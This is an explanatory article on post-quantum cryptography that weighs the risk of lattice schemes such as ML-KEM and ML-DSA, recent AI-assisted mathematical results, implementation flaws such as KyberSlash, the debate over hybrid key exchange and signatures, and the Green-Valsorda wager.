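Repeating one idea adds little to d, the chance that the searches would find an attack if one exists. Suppose five searches each have a 20% chance of finding it. If the searches are independent, their combined chance is about 67%, and when all five fail, a 20% starting risk that an attack exists falls to about 8%. If all five use the same idea and would miss the same attacks, the combined chance is still 20% and the risk falls only to about 17%.

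A strong new search that finds nothing counts in a scheme's favour. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no improvement in classical attacks on any mainstream lattice scheme, and none in quantum attacks on the unstructured ones. If older searches left a risk of 13%, and this one would have found half of the attacks they missed, the risk falls to 7%. But the figure of half is invented, because outsiders don't know how hard Anthropic looked. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. Anyone estimating the real share would need those facts.

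### Why years are a poor unit

People usually measure a scheme's record in years. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, a scheme that has gone n years without a break has a 1/(n + 2) chance of being broken in the next year and an m/(n + m + 1) chance of being broken within the next m years.

| | Years unbroken | Chance of a break in the next year | In the next 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
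| SIKE's key exchange, early 2022 | 11 | 8% | 56% |
| Learning with errors, 2026 | 21 | 4% | 41% |
| McEliece, 2026 | 48 | 2% | 23% |

Laplace's rule treats each year as another toss of the same coin and assumes that we start with no idea how biased the coin is. Neither assumption suits cryptography. A scheme either has a feasible attack or it doesn't, and the passage of time doesn't change that. Under Laplace's rule, though, every scheme is certain to be broken eventually, because the second formula approaches 1 as m grows. The model using q and d allows a secure scheme to stay secure forever, while only people's confidence in it changes.

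The amount of searching for attacks also varies from year to year. Laplace's rule gives the same estimate for a scheme that nobody has looked at for 20 years as for one that hundreds of people have attacked for 20 years. In many of McEliece's 48 years, attackers were refining one method, while a single year of large-scale AI search may explore more possible attacks than the previous ten years did. A better record would list the separate ideas people had tried and the effort behind each. Nobody keeps such a record, which is probably why people still count years.

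The rule works as a check on overconfidence. Someone who puts the chance that learning with errors will be broken in the next 15 years at 1%, rather than the rule's 41%, needs a reason other than the problem's age.

### Proofs about random keys

Apart from a scheme's age, lattice cryptographers most often cite worst-case-to-average-case reductions as a reason to trust it. These are theorems, like Regev's, that turn a solver for random instances of a problem into a solver for the hardest instances.

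Bernstein describes a very simple proof, in the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), that anyone who can break random elliptic-curve keys can break all of them. An attacker has a public point sG, where G is a fixed starting point and s is the secret number. The attacker picks a random number r and adds rG, which gives a random point (s + r)G. A solver for random points returns s + r, and subtracting r leaves s. So either all keys are easy to break or almost none are, but the argument doesn't show which.

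Regev's theorem turns a worst-case problem into a random one with more dimensions. In Peikert's rough illustration, a worst-case problem in n dimensions becomes a random one in 10n. The largest version of ML-KEM has 1,024 dimensions. At that ratio, even an unstructured scheme of the same size would be guaranteed only to be as hard to break as worst-case problems in about 100 dimensions. Computers can already solve lattice problems of that size. The attack on HAWK-256 solved one in 129 dimensions within a few hours. The theorem would still be true, but it would give no practical assurance that the scheme was secure.

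Researchers have disputed how large a scheme must be before the theorem covers it. By Bernstein's account, Peikert once told a committee of the US National Academies that a few thousand dimensions would be enough for FrodoKEM, and in 2021 drew attention to a claim of 1,460. In 2023 Joel Gärtner pointed out that the claim of 1,460 came from confusing two versions of a lattice problem, one asking for an exact answer and an easier one that accepts an approximate answer. He then worked out a complete proof and tried to get the dimension as low as possible, but it remained well above 10,000. So no such theorem covers any lattice scheme at the dimensions in use.

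The problem that a reduction relies on can also turn out to be weak. A 2012 theorem by Vadim Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev shows that ring-LWE, the most compact structured form of learning with errors, is hard if worst-case problems on "ideal lattices" are hard. These are lattices made from a single block of shifted rows. Researchers have since found a fast quantum attack on a well-known 2009 encryption scheme built on ideal lattices. According to the cr.yp.to blog, no expert would now rest security on ideal lattices. Ring-LWE itself is unbroken, but the theorem offers less reason to trust it than it seemed to in 2012. Kyber's designers used several blocks instead of one, partly because of this line of attacks.

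A security proof may also allow the finished scheme to be many bits weaker than the hard problem it rests on, and attackers can sometimes exploit that gap. Bernstein showed that if people send 2^40 messages to one public key in an early version of FrodoKEM-640, an attacker could decrypt one of them with a large computation that is feasible today. FrodoKEM's designers changed the scheme. Kyber's corresponding proof also has a gap, and nobody has shown whether attackers can exploit it.

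Reductions still provide some evidence. For unstructured lattices, a method that broke random keys at every size would also solve lattice problems that no one knows how to solve efficiently, so a weakness in the way the scheme picks its keys is less likely. This justifies starting with a lower q, but it doesn't determine how much lower, and it can't replace an estimate of how much computation an attack would take at 1,024 dimensions.

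### The closest vector result of August 2026

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published a result on the closest vector problem that lattice cryptographers had not expected. The problem is to find the point in a lattice nearest to a given target point. In an easier, approximate version, any lattice point whose distance from the target is within a certain factor of the smallest is a solution. Researchers had known since the late 1990s that this version is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for any constant factor and for some factors that grow extremely slowly, but they had made no further progress in more than twenty years.

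OpenAI's model proved that approximating the closest lattice point to a target within a factor of n^(1/400) is NP-hard, where n is the number of dimensions. The proof turns a 3-SAT puzzle into a lattice and a target. If the puzzle has a solution, the target lies close to the lattice, and otherwise it lies much farther away, so finding even a roughly closest point would show whether the puzzle has a solution. Peikert said he would have bet against the result and called the proof original and elegant. When he asked an AI model to improve the exponent, it reached 1/28 by tightening the proof's bookkeeping. Within days, someone known online as Mira used AI models to reach every exponent below 1/2.

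NP-hardness proofs almost certainly can't reach the factors used in cryptography. Peikert gives n, n^1.5 and n² as examples of those factors, which in 1,024 dimensions run from about a thousand to about a million. The obstacle appears at √n, which is only 32 in that case. From that factor upwards, there is always a short, checkable proof when the target is far from the lattice, which is the problem's "no" answer. Complexity theorists don't expect any NP-hard problem to have short proofs of its "no" answers, so an NP-hardness proof at √n would overturn much of what they believe.

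The result also concerns the hardest instances, while a cryptosystem uses random ones, and it doesn't establish how much computation is needed to solve an instance of any particular size. Peikert himself describes the extra confidence as "kind of a vibes thing". He reasons that the best fast algorithms only achieve factors close to 2^n, so the factors used in cryptography are much closer to those now known to be hard. That is a fair reason to lower q a little, but it guarantees nothing about the security of ML-KEM.

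Results on another lattice problem went in the opposite direction that summer. Since 2015, the best proven method for finding the shortest vector in a lattice had taken about 2^n steps. Then three papers within about three days lowered this to roughly 2^(0.73n), including *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in 2^(0.7314n+o(n)) Time* (Gao, Feng and Hu, 2026). *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in 2^(n/2+o(n)) Time* (Hhan, 2026) brought it down to 2^(n/2). Peikert saw no effect of the first of these improvements on security estimates, because attackers already have faster methods that work in practice without a proof. Still, better techniques substantially improved a bound that had stood for eleven years.

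### Security lost a few bits at a time

Lattice schemes have lost strength slowly, unlike SIKE, which collapsed within weeks. A 2010 proposal for encryption based on learning with errors used 256 dimensions and estimated that an attack would take about 2^150 operations. According to the cr.yp.to blog, many papers each removed a few bits from that estimate, until 256 dimensions offered nowhere near that much security. FrodoKEM follows the 2010 design but starts at 640 dimensions.

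Attacks on learning with errors have continued to improve. There are two main kinds. A primal attack looks for the secret as an unusually short vector in a lattice, while a dual attack uses short vectors in a related lattice to test guesses about the secret. During the competition, Kyber's designers had estimated that the primal attack on Kyber-512 would take about 10 bits more work than the target, and that dual attacks would take significantly more still. In April 2025 researchers announced that an improved dual attack put Kyber-512, Kyber-768 and Kyber-1024 about 3.5, 11.9 and 12.3 bits below their targets.

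Léo Ducas, who helped design Kyber, replied with a list of places where he thought the team had undercounted the work the attack requires. Uri (2025), in *Boring cryptography, and the opposite extreme*, forwarded his reply to an internet standards mailing list. One omission accounted for 2.5 bits and another for about 5 at the lowest security level. Correcting both puts Kyber-512 about 4 bits above its target instead of 3.5 below. Ducas also doubted that the calculation used enough precision, but he agreed that dual attacks now deserved to be taken seriously and performed about as well as primal ones. These estimates are uncertain enough that two careful analyses of the same attack differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

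More speed-ups of a few bits each followed in October and December 2025. In February 2026, *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE* (Ogilvie 2026) showed that attackers can use the symmetries of structured lattices to do better than they could against unstructured lattices of the same size. *Careful with the Ring* (Hou and Jiang 2026) independently presented a similar attack. Bernstein estimates that these attacks reduce ML-KEM's security by a few bits. The reduction is small, but Kyber's designers had estimated its security as if the structure made no difference.

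Losses of this kind are less dangerous than a sudden break, because users get a warning and can move to larger keys. If attacks improved by 3 bits a year, ML-KEM-768 would take about 21 years to lose its 64-bit margin over the lowest security level, though ML-KEM-512 has no such margin. A steady average also does not rule out one large jump, or attackers who find improvements first and keep them secret.

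### Two readings of the same record

Bernstein compares lattice security to a crumbling cliff. He asks whether the dimensions in use today will look as naive in 15 years as 256 does now, and points out that attacks on elliptic curves were far more stable twenty years ago than attacks on lattices are today. He also objects to how defenders describe the danger. In June 2026 a supporter of ML-KEM wrote that, at the sizes in use, no known attack exploited its structure to do better than general lattice methods. Bernstein argues that each qualification in that sentence excludes a group of attacks that did succeed, and February's results had already made the sentence false. He has a stake in the argument as a designer of Classic McEliece, but his factual points are easy to check. In reply, Ducas disputes the size of the losses but doesn't deny that they happen.

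Peikert, who co-wrote some of the theorems that Bernstein criticises, puts more weight on having an explanation of why a scheme is secure. He can point to reductions and the closest vector result for lattices, but he has never heard a convincing account of why McEliece should be secure. Designers proposed many McEliece variants with smaller keys or different codes, and attackers broke nearly all of them. The original survived for reasons that he thinks nobody understands deeply.

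Attacks on McEliece may have improved slowly because the scheme is strong, or because everyone was trying the same thing, and the August 2026 paper supports the second explanation. The many small attacks on lattices show that researchers are searching actively, which raises d for the kind of large break that would have stood out. They also show that nobody has yet found the best possible attack. On this evidence, neither scheme deserves trust merely for being unbroken. Bernstein's practical worry remains even if Peikert is right about the mathematics, because nobody can work out from a theorem without numbers how many dimensions are enough.

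### A belief that failed

The exponential time hypothesis was unproved but highly respected. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of published results depended on it. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation in October 2026.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods using on/off switches. The method counts the settings of n switches that obey a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches. If the rules fall into two groups with no switches in common, one can count the settings for each group separately and multiply, which saves a great deal of work. Hard puzzles don't split like this, so the method adds a number, T, that changes the rules. When T is zero, the puzzle is the original one. At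 certain other values of T, the puzzle nearly splits, and the result changes so smoothly with T that computing it at a few of those values is enough to work out the result at zero.

Three on/off switches have eight possible settings, and five of them obey both the rule "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and the rule "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". The rules share switch 2, so they can't be counted separately. If we replace switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3, the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second rule depends only on switch 3, so we can multiply the three good settings for the first rule by the one for the second to get 3. Knowing this value and the slope of −2, we can work back to the original count of 5 at T = 0. Finding the slope takes the most computation, and most of the work in the real proof goes into limiting that computation.

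The gain is real but tiny. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's sharpest proof. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the puzzle too large for anyone to write down. Better constants won't help much, because *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) attributes the distance from practical use to the form of the running time.

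The refutation therefore doesn't directly make anything easier to attack, but it weakens the argument that a belief must be sound because many experts have held it for decades. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler proof followed the two original ones within about a month. If several routes to an answer existed and nobody took any of them for 27 years, the earlier search was weaker than people thought, and d should be lower for other beliefs that rested on the same sort of evidence.

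How far trust should fall is debatable, because the hypothesis was unusually easy to refute. Any improvement on exponential time, however slight, was enough. Brunner and colleagues fall back on a weaker belief from 1990, the satisfiability hypothesis, which they prove equivalent to saying that 3-SAT has no algorithm running in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The October algorithms are nowhere near that fast. A cryptosystem needs a different kind of assumption, that an attack takes too much computation at one particular size, and an algorithm can refute an assumption about how running time grows without refuting that one.

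The classical attacks on structured lattices that followed from the refutation have the same limitation. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, gives one such attack. It starts with the simple case of ring-LWE in which every entry of the secret is 0 or 1 and the errors fall in a small known range. The attack rewrites the equations as a network of yes-or-no constraints and applies the counting method to it. Its running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially, but the solver starts to help only at sizes so astronomically large that the note can't give a point where the attack beats existing ones.

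Unstructured lattices aren't completely exempt from such results. A month before the refutation, Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, proved that some forms of unstructured learning with errors can also be solved in slightly less than exponential time. The exponent is proportional to n/ln ln n, where n is the dimension, and ln ln n is still below 2 when n is 1,024. Hu's analysis doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM.

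Elliptic curves were also affected. According to *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, researchers in Bochum used the refutation to build a classical attack that takes 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)) steps for a b-bit curve. If the unknown constant is one and the logarithm is base 2, that is about 2^152 steps for a 256-bit curve, more than the roughly 2^128 needed for the old attack. The Bochum paper doesn't estimate the work needed to break real keys. In early December, Cook (2026) wrote in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* about unconfirmed rumours of further progress against 256-bit curves.

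## Keeping the old scheme as a second layer

An organisation that doesn't fully trust ML-KEM or ML-DSA can keep its elliptic-curve system running alongside the new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Engineers call this combination a hybrid. Most post-quantum web traffic already works this way. People still disagree, sometimes bitterly, about whether to use hybrids for signatures too and whether internet standards should offer ML-KEM on its own.

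### Two secrets, one key

TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, has a hybrid key exchange called X25519MLKEM768. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026), a proposed internet standard, defines it and two hybrids that use other curves.

The browser sends a 32-byte X25519 public value and a 1,184-byte ML-KEM-768 public key. The server replies with its own X25519 value and a random secret, encrypted under the browser's ML-KEM key into 1,088 bytes. Each side now holds two 32-byte shared secrets, one from each scheme. It joins them and puts all 64 bytes through a hash-based function, which produces the keys for AES. An attacker who has broken only one scheme knows half of the input but would still have to guess the other 256 bits, and a wrong guess gives keys unrelated to the real ones.

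Keeping the elliptic-curve layer adds little overhead, because nearly all the extra data comes from ML-KEM. According to Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, the elliptic-curve half takes about 100 microseconds on an old processor and adds 32 bytes, which is negligible next to network delay. By October 2025, the hybrid X25519MLKEM768 accounted for most of the post-quantum traffic at Cloudflare, according to Preuß Mattsson (2025).

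### Why signatures are harder to double

A signer can also use both schemes, signing the message once with an elliptic-curve key and once with an ML-DSA key. The recipient must reject the message unless both signatures are valid, because otherwise an attacker would need to forge only the easier one. A signature in Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme, adds less than 3% to the size of even the smallest ML-DSA signature.

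The difficulty is managing the keys. In a web connection, the key-exchange keys last for seconds and nobody has to store or label them. Signature keys sit in certificates, backups and hardware for years, and every program that handles them has to recognise their type. Valsorda points out that the draft standard for double signatures in certificates has 18 types of combined key, and that developers would have to agree on how to treat them and present them to users. He makes an exception for systems that can already demand several signatures from separate keys, which can require one old signature and one new one.

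### When both halves fail

Suppose the old scheme has a 30% chance of being broken while the data still matters, and the new one has a 5% chance. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%. Using the new scheme alone leaves a risk of 5%, so keeping the old scheme as a second layer cuts the risk by 70%.

If one cause can break both schemes, keeping the old one reduces the risk by less than if they failed independently. The chance that both are broken is the 5% chance that the new scheme is broken, multiplied by the chance that the old one is broken given that the new one has been.

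| Chance that the old scheme falls if the new one does | Chance that both fall |
| --- | --- |
| 30% (independent) | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 100% | 5% |

The chance that both schemes fail can't exceed 5%, the chance that the new one fails. An unlikely event that breaks both can still account for much of the joint risk. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening and the schemes otherwise fail independently, the joint risk is about 2.2%, and nearly half of that comes from the shared event.

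By this arithmetic, the second layer helps least with data that must stay secret longest. Shaw's curves give around a 90% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within 25 years. For a medical record that must stay secret that long, the joint risk would be 4.5%, only slightly lower than with ML-KEM alone. But this calculation assumes that X25519 gives no protection once such a computer exists. Each web connection has its own X25519 key, so an attacker who had broken ML-KEM would still have to use the quantum computer on every recorded connection, and early machines would be slow.

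### What could break both

Elliptic-curve and lattice cryptography rely on different mathematical problems, and most of the recent attacks on lattices don't work against X25519. But the two risks aren't completely independent. Researchers used the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 to build new classical attacks on both structured lattices and elliptic curves, though neither attack is practical.

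A quantum computer would certainly break the old scheme, and the same machine would also break the new one if a fast quantum attack on lattices exists. The second layer therefore mainly protects against classical attacks on the new scheme and faulty software.

Software can also fail in ways that defeat both halves. If an attacker exploits a memory error in the ML-KEM code to take control of the whole program, the X25519 code in the same program gives no protection. Both halves also usually take their random numbers from the same generator, so a bad generator makes both secrets guessable. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports a subtler problem raised by Jacob Appelbaum. In ML-KEM, the party that decrypts also learns a number that came straight from the other side's random generator. If that generator were like Dual EC, an old US standard that many cryptographers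 believe contained a back door, whoever held the back door could use the number to predict the next ones. If those included the X25519 secret, adding ML-KEM would have helped the attacker break X25519.

### KyberSlash and a repeated random number

Other software flaws weaken only one of the two layers. To decrypt a message, ML-KEM rounds some secret numbers, which the designers' software did by dividing them by 3,329. On some processors, division takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. An attacker who sent chosen messages and timed the responses could gradually work out the secret key. The researchers who discovered this flaw, called KyberSlash, recovered keys from a Raspberry Pi 2 and a small Arm chip, in minutes with one version of the attack and in a few hours with another.

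The cr.yp.to blog counts three rounds of emergency patches to the reference software for timing attacks: two for KyberSlash, and one for Clangover, in which a compiler turned carefully written code into code whose timing depended on the secret. Most Kyber libraries had to issue KyberSlash patches. The mathematics of ML-KEM was never at fault, and in a hybrid the attacker would still have had to break X25519. (A browser uses each ML-KEM key once, which gives an attacker little to time. Keys that stay in use for months are more exposed.)

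Signature software has had an even worse flaw. To sign a message, ML-DSA computes z = cs + y, where s is part of the secret key, c is a public value that depends on the message, and y is a list of fresh random numbers that hide cs. In 2017 the official software for Dilithium, as ML-DSA was then called, used each random number in two neighbouring positions of y. Subtracting one position of z from the next cancels the random numbers and leaves a linear equation in the secret. Bernstein reintroduced the mistake into ML-DSA software with a small change that a programmer could easily make by accident. His program recovered a working signing key from two signatures in one second on one laptop core. The faulty software passes typical tests because its signatures are valid.

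### Bernstein's estimate of breakable keys

In June 2026 Bernstein tried to estimate how many keys such flaws will expose and compare that with how many an early quantum computer could break. He started with a 2021 study of vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries and added several assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New ML-DSA code | 50 libraries, 100,000–200,000 lines in all | measured sizes, guessed number of libraries |
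| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 new lines | 0.45–1.19 | record of two older libraries |
| Share that are severe | 1 in 8 | cryptographic flaws in older libraries |
| Share fixed each year | 20% | average lifetime of about 5 years in older libraries |
| Severe flaws that also defeat the other half | 1 in 5 | guess |
| Signature keys in use | 2^30, about 1.1 billion | guess |
| First secret quantum attack | 2029, 2^15 keys in the first year | his own forecast, and Google's estimate of 18 minutes per key |

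The first two rows give between 45 and 237 vulnerabilities. Bernstein settles on 100, or two per library. He counts a flaw as severe only if it lets an attacker quickly forge signatures on any message. If one in eight flaws is severe, about a quarter of new libraries have a severe flaw at release. Half the libraries in his model date from the start of 2025 and half from the start of 2026. If a fifth of the flaws are fixed each year, 18% of ML-DSA keys in 2027 come from a vulnerable library.

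He estimates that 1.6% of keys are breakable for Ed25519, whose software has had more than a decade of use and repair. If every message carries both signatures, 4.1% of keys are breakable, mostly because of ML-DSA flaws that let an attacker take over the whole program. In his estimate, the first quantum computer breaks about 33,000 elliptic-curve keys in 2029. By then repairs have reduced the share of vulnerable ML-DSA keys to 11.5%, but that is still about 124 million keys, nearly 4,000 times as many.

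Bernstein's absolute numbers depend on guesses and are probably far too high for the near future. One security firm found no post-quantum certificates among its customers in late 2026, so there won't be a billion ML-DSA keys in use in 2027. Bernstein acknowledges that a slow rollout would lower his figures. He also assumes that attackers promptly find every flaw, and he spreads the risk over 50 libraries, although a few well-reviewed ones may end up producing most of the keys. He leaves out the effect of AI, which is used both to write new code and to find bugs in it. So far he has found eight published vulnerabilities in newer Dilithium and ML-DSA libraries, none of them severe by his definition.

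Bernstein's main conclusion holds even if these inputs change a lot. Suppose ML-DSA software were as reliable as Ed25519 software, with 1.6% of keys vulnerable in each. Then 1.6% of keys would be breakable with ML-DSA alone, but only about 0.7% with both signatures. The pair would do worse only if severe flaws were more common in the old software than in the new. He also leaves out the risk of a mathematical attack on ML-DSA, and including it would increase the advantage of signing twice.

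Whether signing twice is safer than staying with Ed25519 alone depends much more on the assumptions. On Bernstein's figures, adding ML-DSA raises the share of breakable keys in 2027 from 1.6% to 4.1%, because some flaws in the new code let an attacker take over the whole program. If only one severe flaw in 20 does this, instead of one in five, the share falls to about 1.2% and adding ML-DSA helps. Bernstein therefore doesn't recommend one option over the other. He suggests running the ML-DSA code in isolation, so that a memory error there can't affect the rest of the program, and expects the pair to be safer than Ed25519 alone if developers do this.

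### The case against requiring hybrids

The NSA doesn't ask for hybrids in the systems it oversees. In its guidance on CNSA 2.0, its set of post-quantum rules, the agency says it is confident in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It argues that a second algorithm complicates standards and products, gives suppliers more combinations to agree on and test, and requires another transition later to remove the old algorithm. The agency accepts hybrids where a protocol needs them for compatibility.

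Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar case in 2023. It added that once a quantum computer can break the old scheme, keeping that scheme adds overhead and complexity but no protection against whoever has the computer. The Centre considers hybrid key exchange a reasonable interim measure, but it thinks hybrid signatures are much harder to manage and prefers to move certificates to post-quantum signatures in one step.

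For key exchange, these objections are weak. Every browser already contains X25519, so keeping it adds only 32 bytes and a few lines of code to combine the two secrets. Nobody has to remove it by a deadline, because a broken X25519 does not weaken a secure post-quantum scheme used alongside it. The British argument about quantum computers is right about an attacker with unlimited machine time, but Bernstein replies that the old scheme still delays attacks until a quantum computer exists, restricts them to those who can afford one, and limits how many keys they can break in a year.

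Bernstein also notes that the NSA itself runs a programme that protects data with two independent layers of encryption, so that a flaw in one implementation doesn't expose the data. The two positions are compatible if the layers come from separate products, because separate products give some protection against a memory error, unlike two algorithms inside one program.

The objections are more serious for signatures. Valsorda accepts that hybrid key exchange was a sensible hedge a couple of years ago. But if organisations must replace their signatures by 2029, he thinks they don't have months to spend on combined keys that only protect against a classical break of ML-DSA before quantum computers arrive. He also thinks lattice schemes are more trustworthy now than when hybrids first appeared. Bernstein answers that a detailed specification for double signatures in TLS already exists and can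 be implemented with almost no new code beyond ML-DSA itself.

Whether double signatures are worthwhile therefore depends largely on how long they delay the migration. If they extend it from five years to six, the chance that a code-breaking machine arrives first rises by about 3 to 6 percentage points on Shaw's curves. With the illustrative odds used earlier, the second signature removes 3.5 points of risk, so the two effects roughly cancel. A delay of a month would clearly be worth it. Delay is also less risky for an ordinary website than for a certification authority, because the first machines would break few keys and the authority's key would be one of the first targets.

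Another objection to double signatures is that nobody can harvest signatures now and exploit them later. Nadim Kobeissi makes this argument, and the cryptography consultancy he founded, Symbolic Software (2026), recommends hybrid key exchange as a transitional measure but calls hybrid signatures "far less necessary". Bernstein replies that harvesting is a reason to add a post-quantum scheme to an elliptic-curve one, whereas the reason to keep the elliptic-curve scheme afterwards is that the new one might fail. He adds that new signature schemes fail at least as readily as new key exchanges.

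In Aumasson's better version of the argument, new signatures can restore security after a break, but nothing can restore the secrecy of recorded traffic, so a second layer is more valuable for key exchange. This argument depends on defenders learning of the break and being able to replace their keys quickly. Defenders would have no warning of a secret attack on ML-DSA, and a device with a fixed key for checking its updates couldn't replace that key.

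### France and Germany

The French and German security agencies give the opposite advice from the NSA. In a 2022 position paper, updated in 2023, France's ANSSI recommends hybrids for both key exchange and signatures. It expects to make the old half optional only after about 2030, if there is enough confidence in the new schemes by then. Germany's BSI also recommends combining lattice schemes with an established scheme wherever possible. Both agencies accept hash-based signatures on their own. Those signatures depend only on a hash function, and cryptographers have far fewer doubts about hash functions than about structured lattices.

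The four agencies know about the same attacks but disagree about which mistake would be worse. The NSA worries more about a slow and complicated migration, while the French and German agencies worry more about a new scheme failing after everyone has discarded the old one. NIST lets buyers choose. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST's final transition plan, from October 2026, phases out RSA and ECC after 2030. The plan also confirms that products with hybrid key exchange can pass FIPS 140, the US government's approval process for cryptographic products.

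### The dispute over ML-KEM alone

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, had to decide whether to publish instructions for using ML-KEM alone in TLS. The IETF has no members and takes no binding votes. The chairs of each working group judge whether participants have reached "rough consensus", and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) then makes the final decision.

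The TLS working group took up the proposal in April 2025, and Bernstein appealed against it repeatedly. A first call for final comments ended that December without consensus. The proposal failed again in February 2026, according to Bernstein's campaign page on cr.yp.to (2026). He accuses the proposal's supporters there of packing the third round, in June and July. One supporter was an NSA employee who had never written to the group's mailing list before. IETF rules allow anyone to take part.

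Supporters wanted a stable specification. Three bodies that set standards for mobile and wireless networks had asked for one or backed its publication. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argued that the document would explain how to use ML-KEM alone without recommending it. Some companies plan to use ML-KEM alone. Bernstein quotes Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer, as saying that a major communications supplier he represents intends to offer that option on its main platform.

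The opponents, who included Bernstein, Kobeissi and the cryptographer Tanja Lange, saw no reason to drop a protection that adds so little overhead. Lange expected readers to take any IETF document as an endorsement, whatever its label. If someone later breaks ML-KEM, they can read every recorded session that relied on it alone, and most users cannot tell which method their connection used.

On July 19 the chairs declared rough consensus to publish. They put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's post-quantum team, asked how they had reached this figure, they declined to release further analysis. Ivezic thinks the decision is defensible because software for ML-KEM alone already exists, but he criticizes the chairs for publishing a figure nobody can check.

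The IESG's *Last Call* opened the document to comments from the whole IETF until August 13, and the IESG planned to decide within weeks. The text was a compromise in which the document would be informational and the official registry would note that the IETF takes no position on whether the method is suitable. The IETF published the hybrid in August as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track, and the registry recommends X25519MLKEM768. So the working group advanced ML-KEM alone but kept the hybrid as the preferred choice.

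Dropping the old scheme met much less resistance for signatures. The IESG's *Document Action* of July 8 approved instructions for using ML-DSA alone in TLS. The IETF's OpenPGP standard for encrypted email, by contrast, allows lattice schemes only in hybrids.

### A different kind of second layer

Anthropic presented a theoretical attack on structured lattices in November 2026, and the panel that reviewed it now encourages hybrids built on different mathematical foundations. A hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM fits that description, but it wouldn't protect against an improved version of this attack. The attack needs a quantum computer, and any machine that could run it could also run Shor's algorithm against X25519.

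Protecting against that danger requires a second post-quantum scheme. FrodoKEM lacks the symmetry that the attack exploits, but it still uses lattices, so a general advance in attacking lattices could weaken both it and ML-KEM. Classic McEliece and HQC are based on error-correcting codes, so they would be more independent of ML-KEM. Developers could keep X25519 as a third layer to protect against classical attacks on the other two schemes and flaws in their software, since it adds little overhead.

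Both code-based schemes require sending far more data than X25519 does. Bernstein's software, PQConnect, gives each server a long-term key that combines X25519 with McEliece, and it protects existing applications without changing them. This approach suits a private network or an archive of state secrets better than a web page that has to load in half a second.

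## Treating confidence in cryptography as a bet

Anyone who sends a secret over the internet relies on two unproved beliefs, which together amount to cryptographic optimism. The first is that some problems are hard enough to make public-key cryptography possible, and the second is that the problems in use today are among them. A break of ML-KEM would refute only the second belief, and only for some schemes, while a fast method for solving every problem in NP would refute both. In April 2026 two cryptographers bet money on which of two widely used schemes would fail first.

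### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds, any of which might be ours. He imagined Carl Friedrich Gauss's schoolteacher trying to embarrass his brilliant pupil with problems Gauss couldn't solve.

| World | What is true there | Cryptography that remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmica | Computers can quickly find any answer they can quickly check | Almost none |
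| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but finding one is about as hard as solving it | Almost none |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to find, but not together with their solutions | Almost none |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Symmetric ciphers and signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Key exchange as well |

In Minicrypt, the teacher can set problems that he knows the answers to but Gauss can't solve. In Cryptomania, the teacher and a favourite pupil can agree on a secret answer by talking in front of the whole class, and Gauss can't work it out. A browser and a bank do the same when they agree on a key over a tapped line.

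Nobody knows which of Impagliazzo's five worlds we live in. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 ruled out none of them. Impagliazzo was writing about ordinary computers, so the migration raises the same question for attackers with quantum computers.

If we turned out to live in Minicrypt, software updates could still carry hash-based signatures, and AES would still work between parties who already shared a key. Valsorda considers such keys fine as long as nobody steals them. A bank could send keys by courier to its branches, but not to every new customer with a browser.

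### The Green and Valsorda wager

On April 11, 2026, Valsorda announced a bet with Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, on whether X25519 or ML-KEM-768 would break first. These are the two halves of the hybrid that protects most post-quantum web traffic. According to daily.dev, which summarises the published terms, Valsorda is betting on quantum computers, so he wins if X25519 breaks first, and Green is betting on lattice cryptanalysis, so he wins if ML-KEM-768 does. SC World's *Cryptographers bet on quantum computing's impact on encryption* reverses the two sides.

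The bet's deadline is December 31, 2040. The loser gives $5,000 to a US charity that the winner picks, and if neither scheme has been broken by then, nobody pays. Other people can join with side bets, and Hall put $1,000 on Valsorda's side. In *The 2040 Cryptography Wager*, he describes a break as a practical one on a real machine, using Shor's algorithm against X25519 or classical lattice cryptanalysis against ML-KEM-768.

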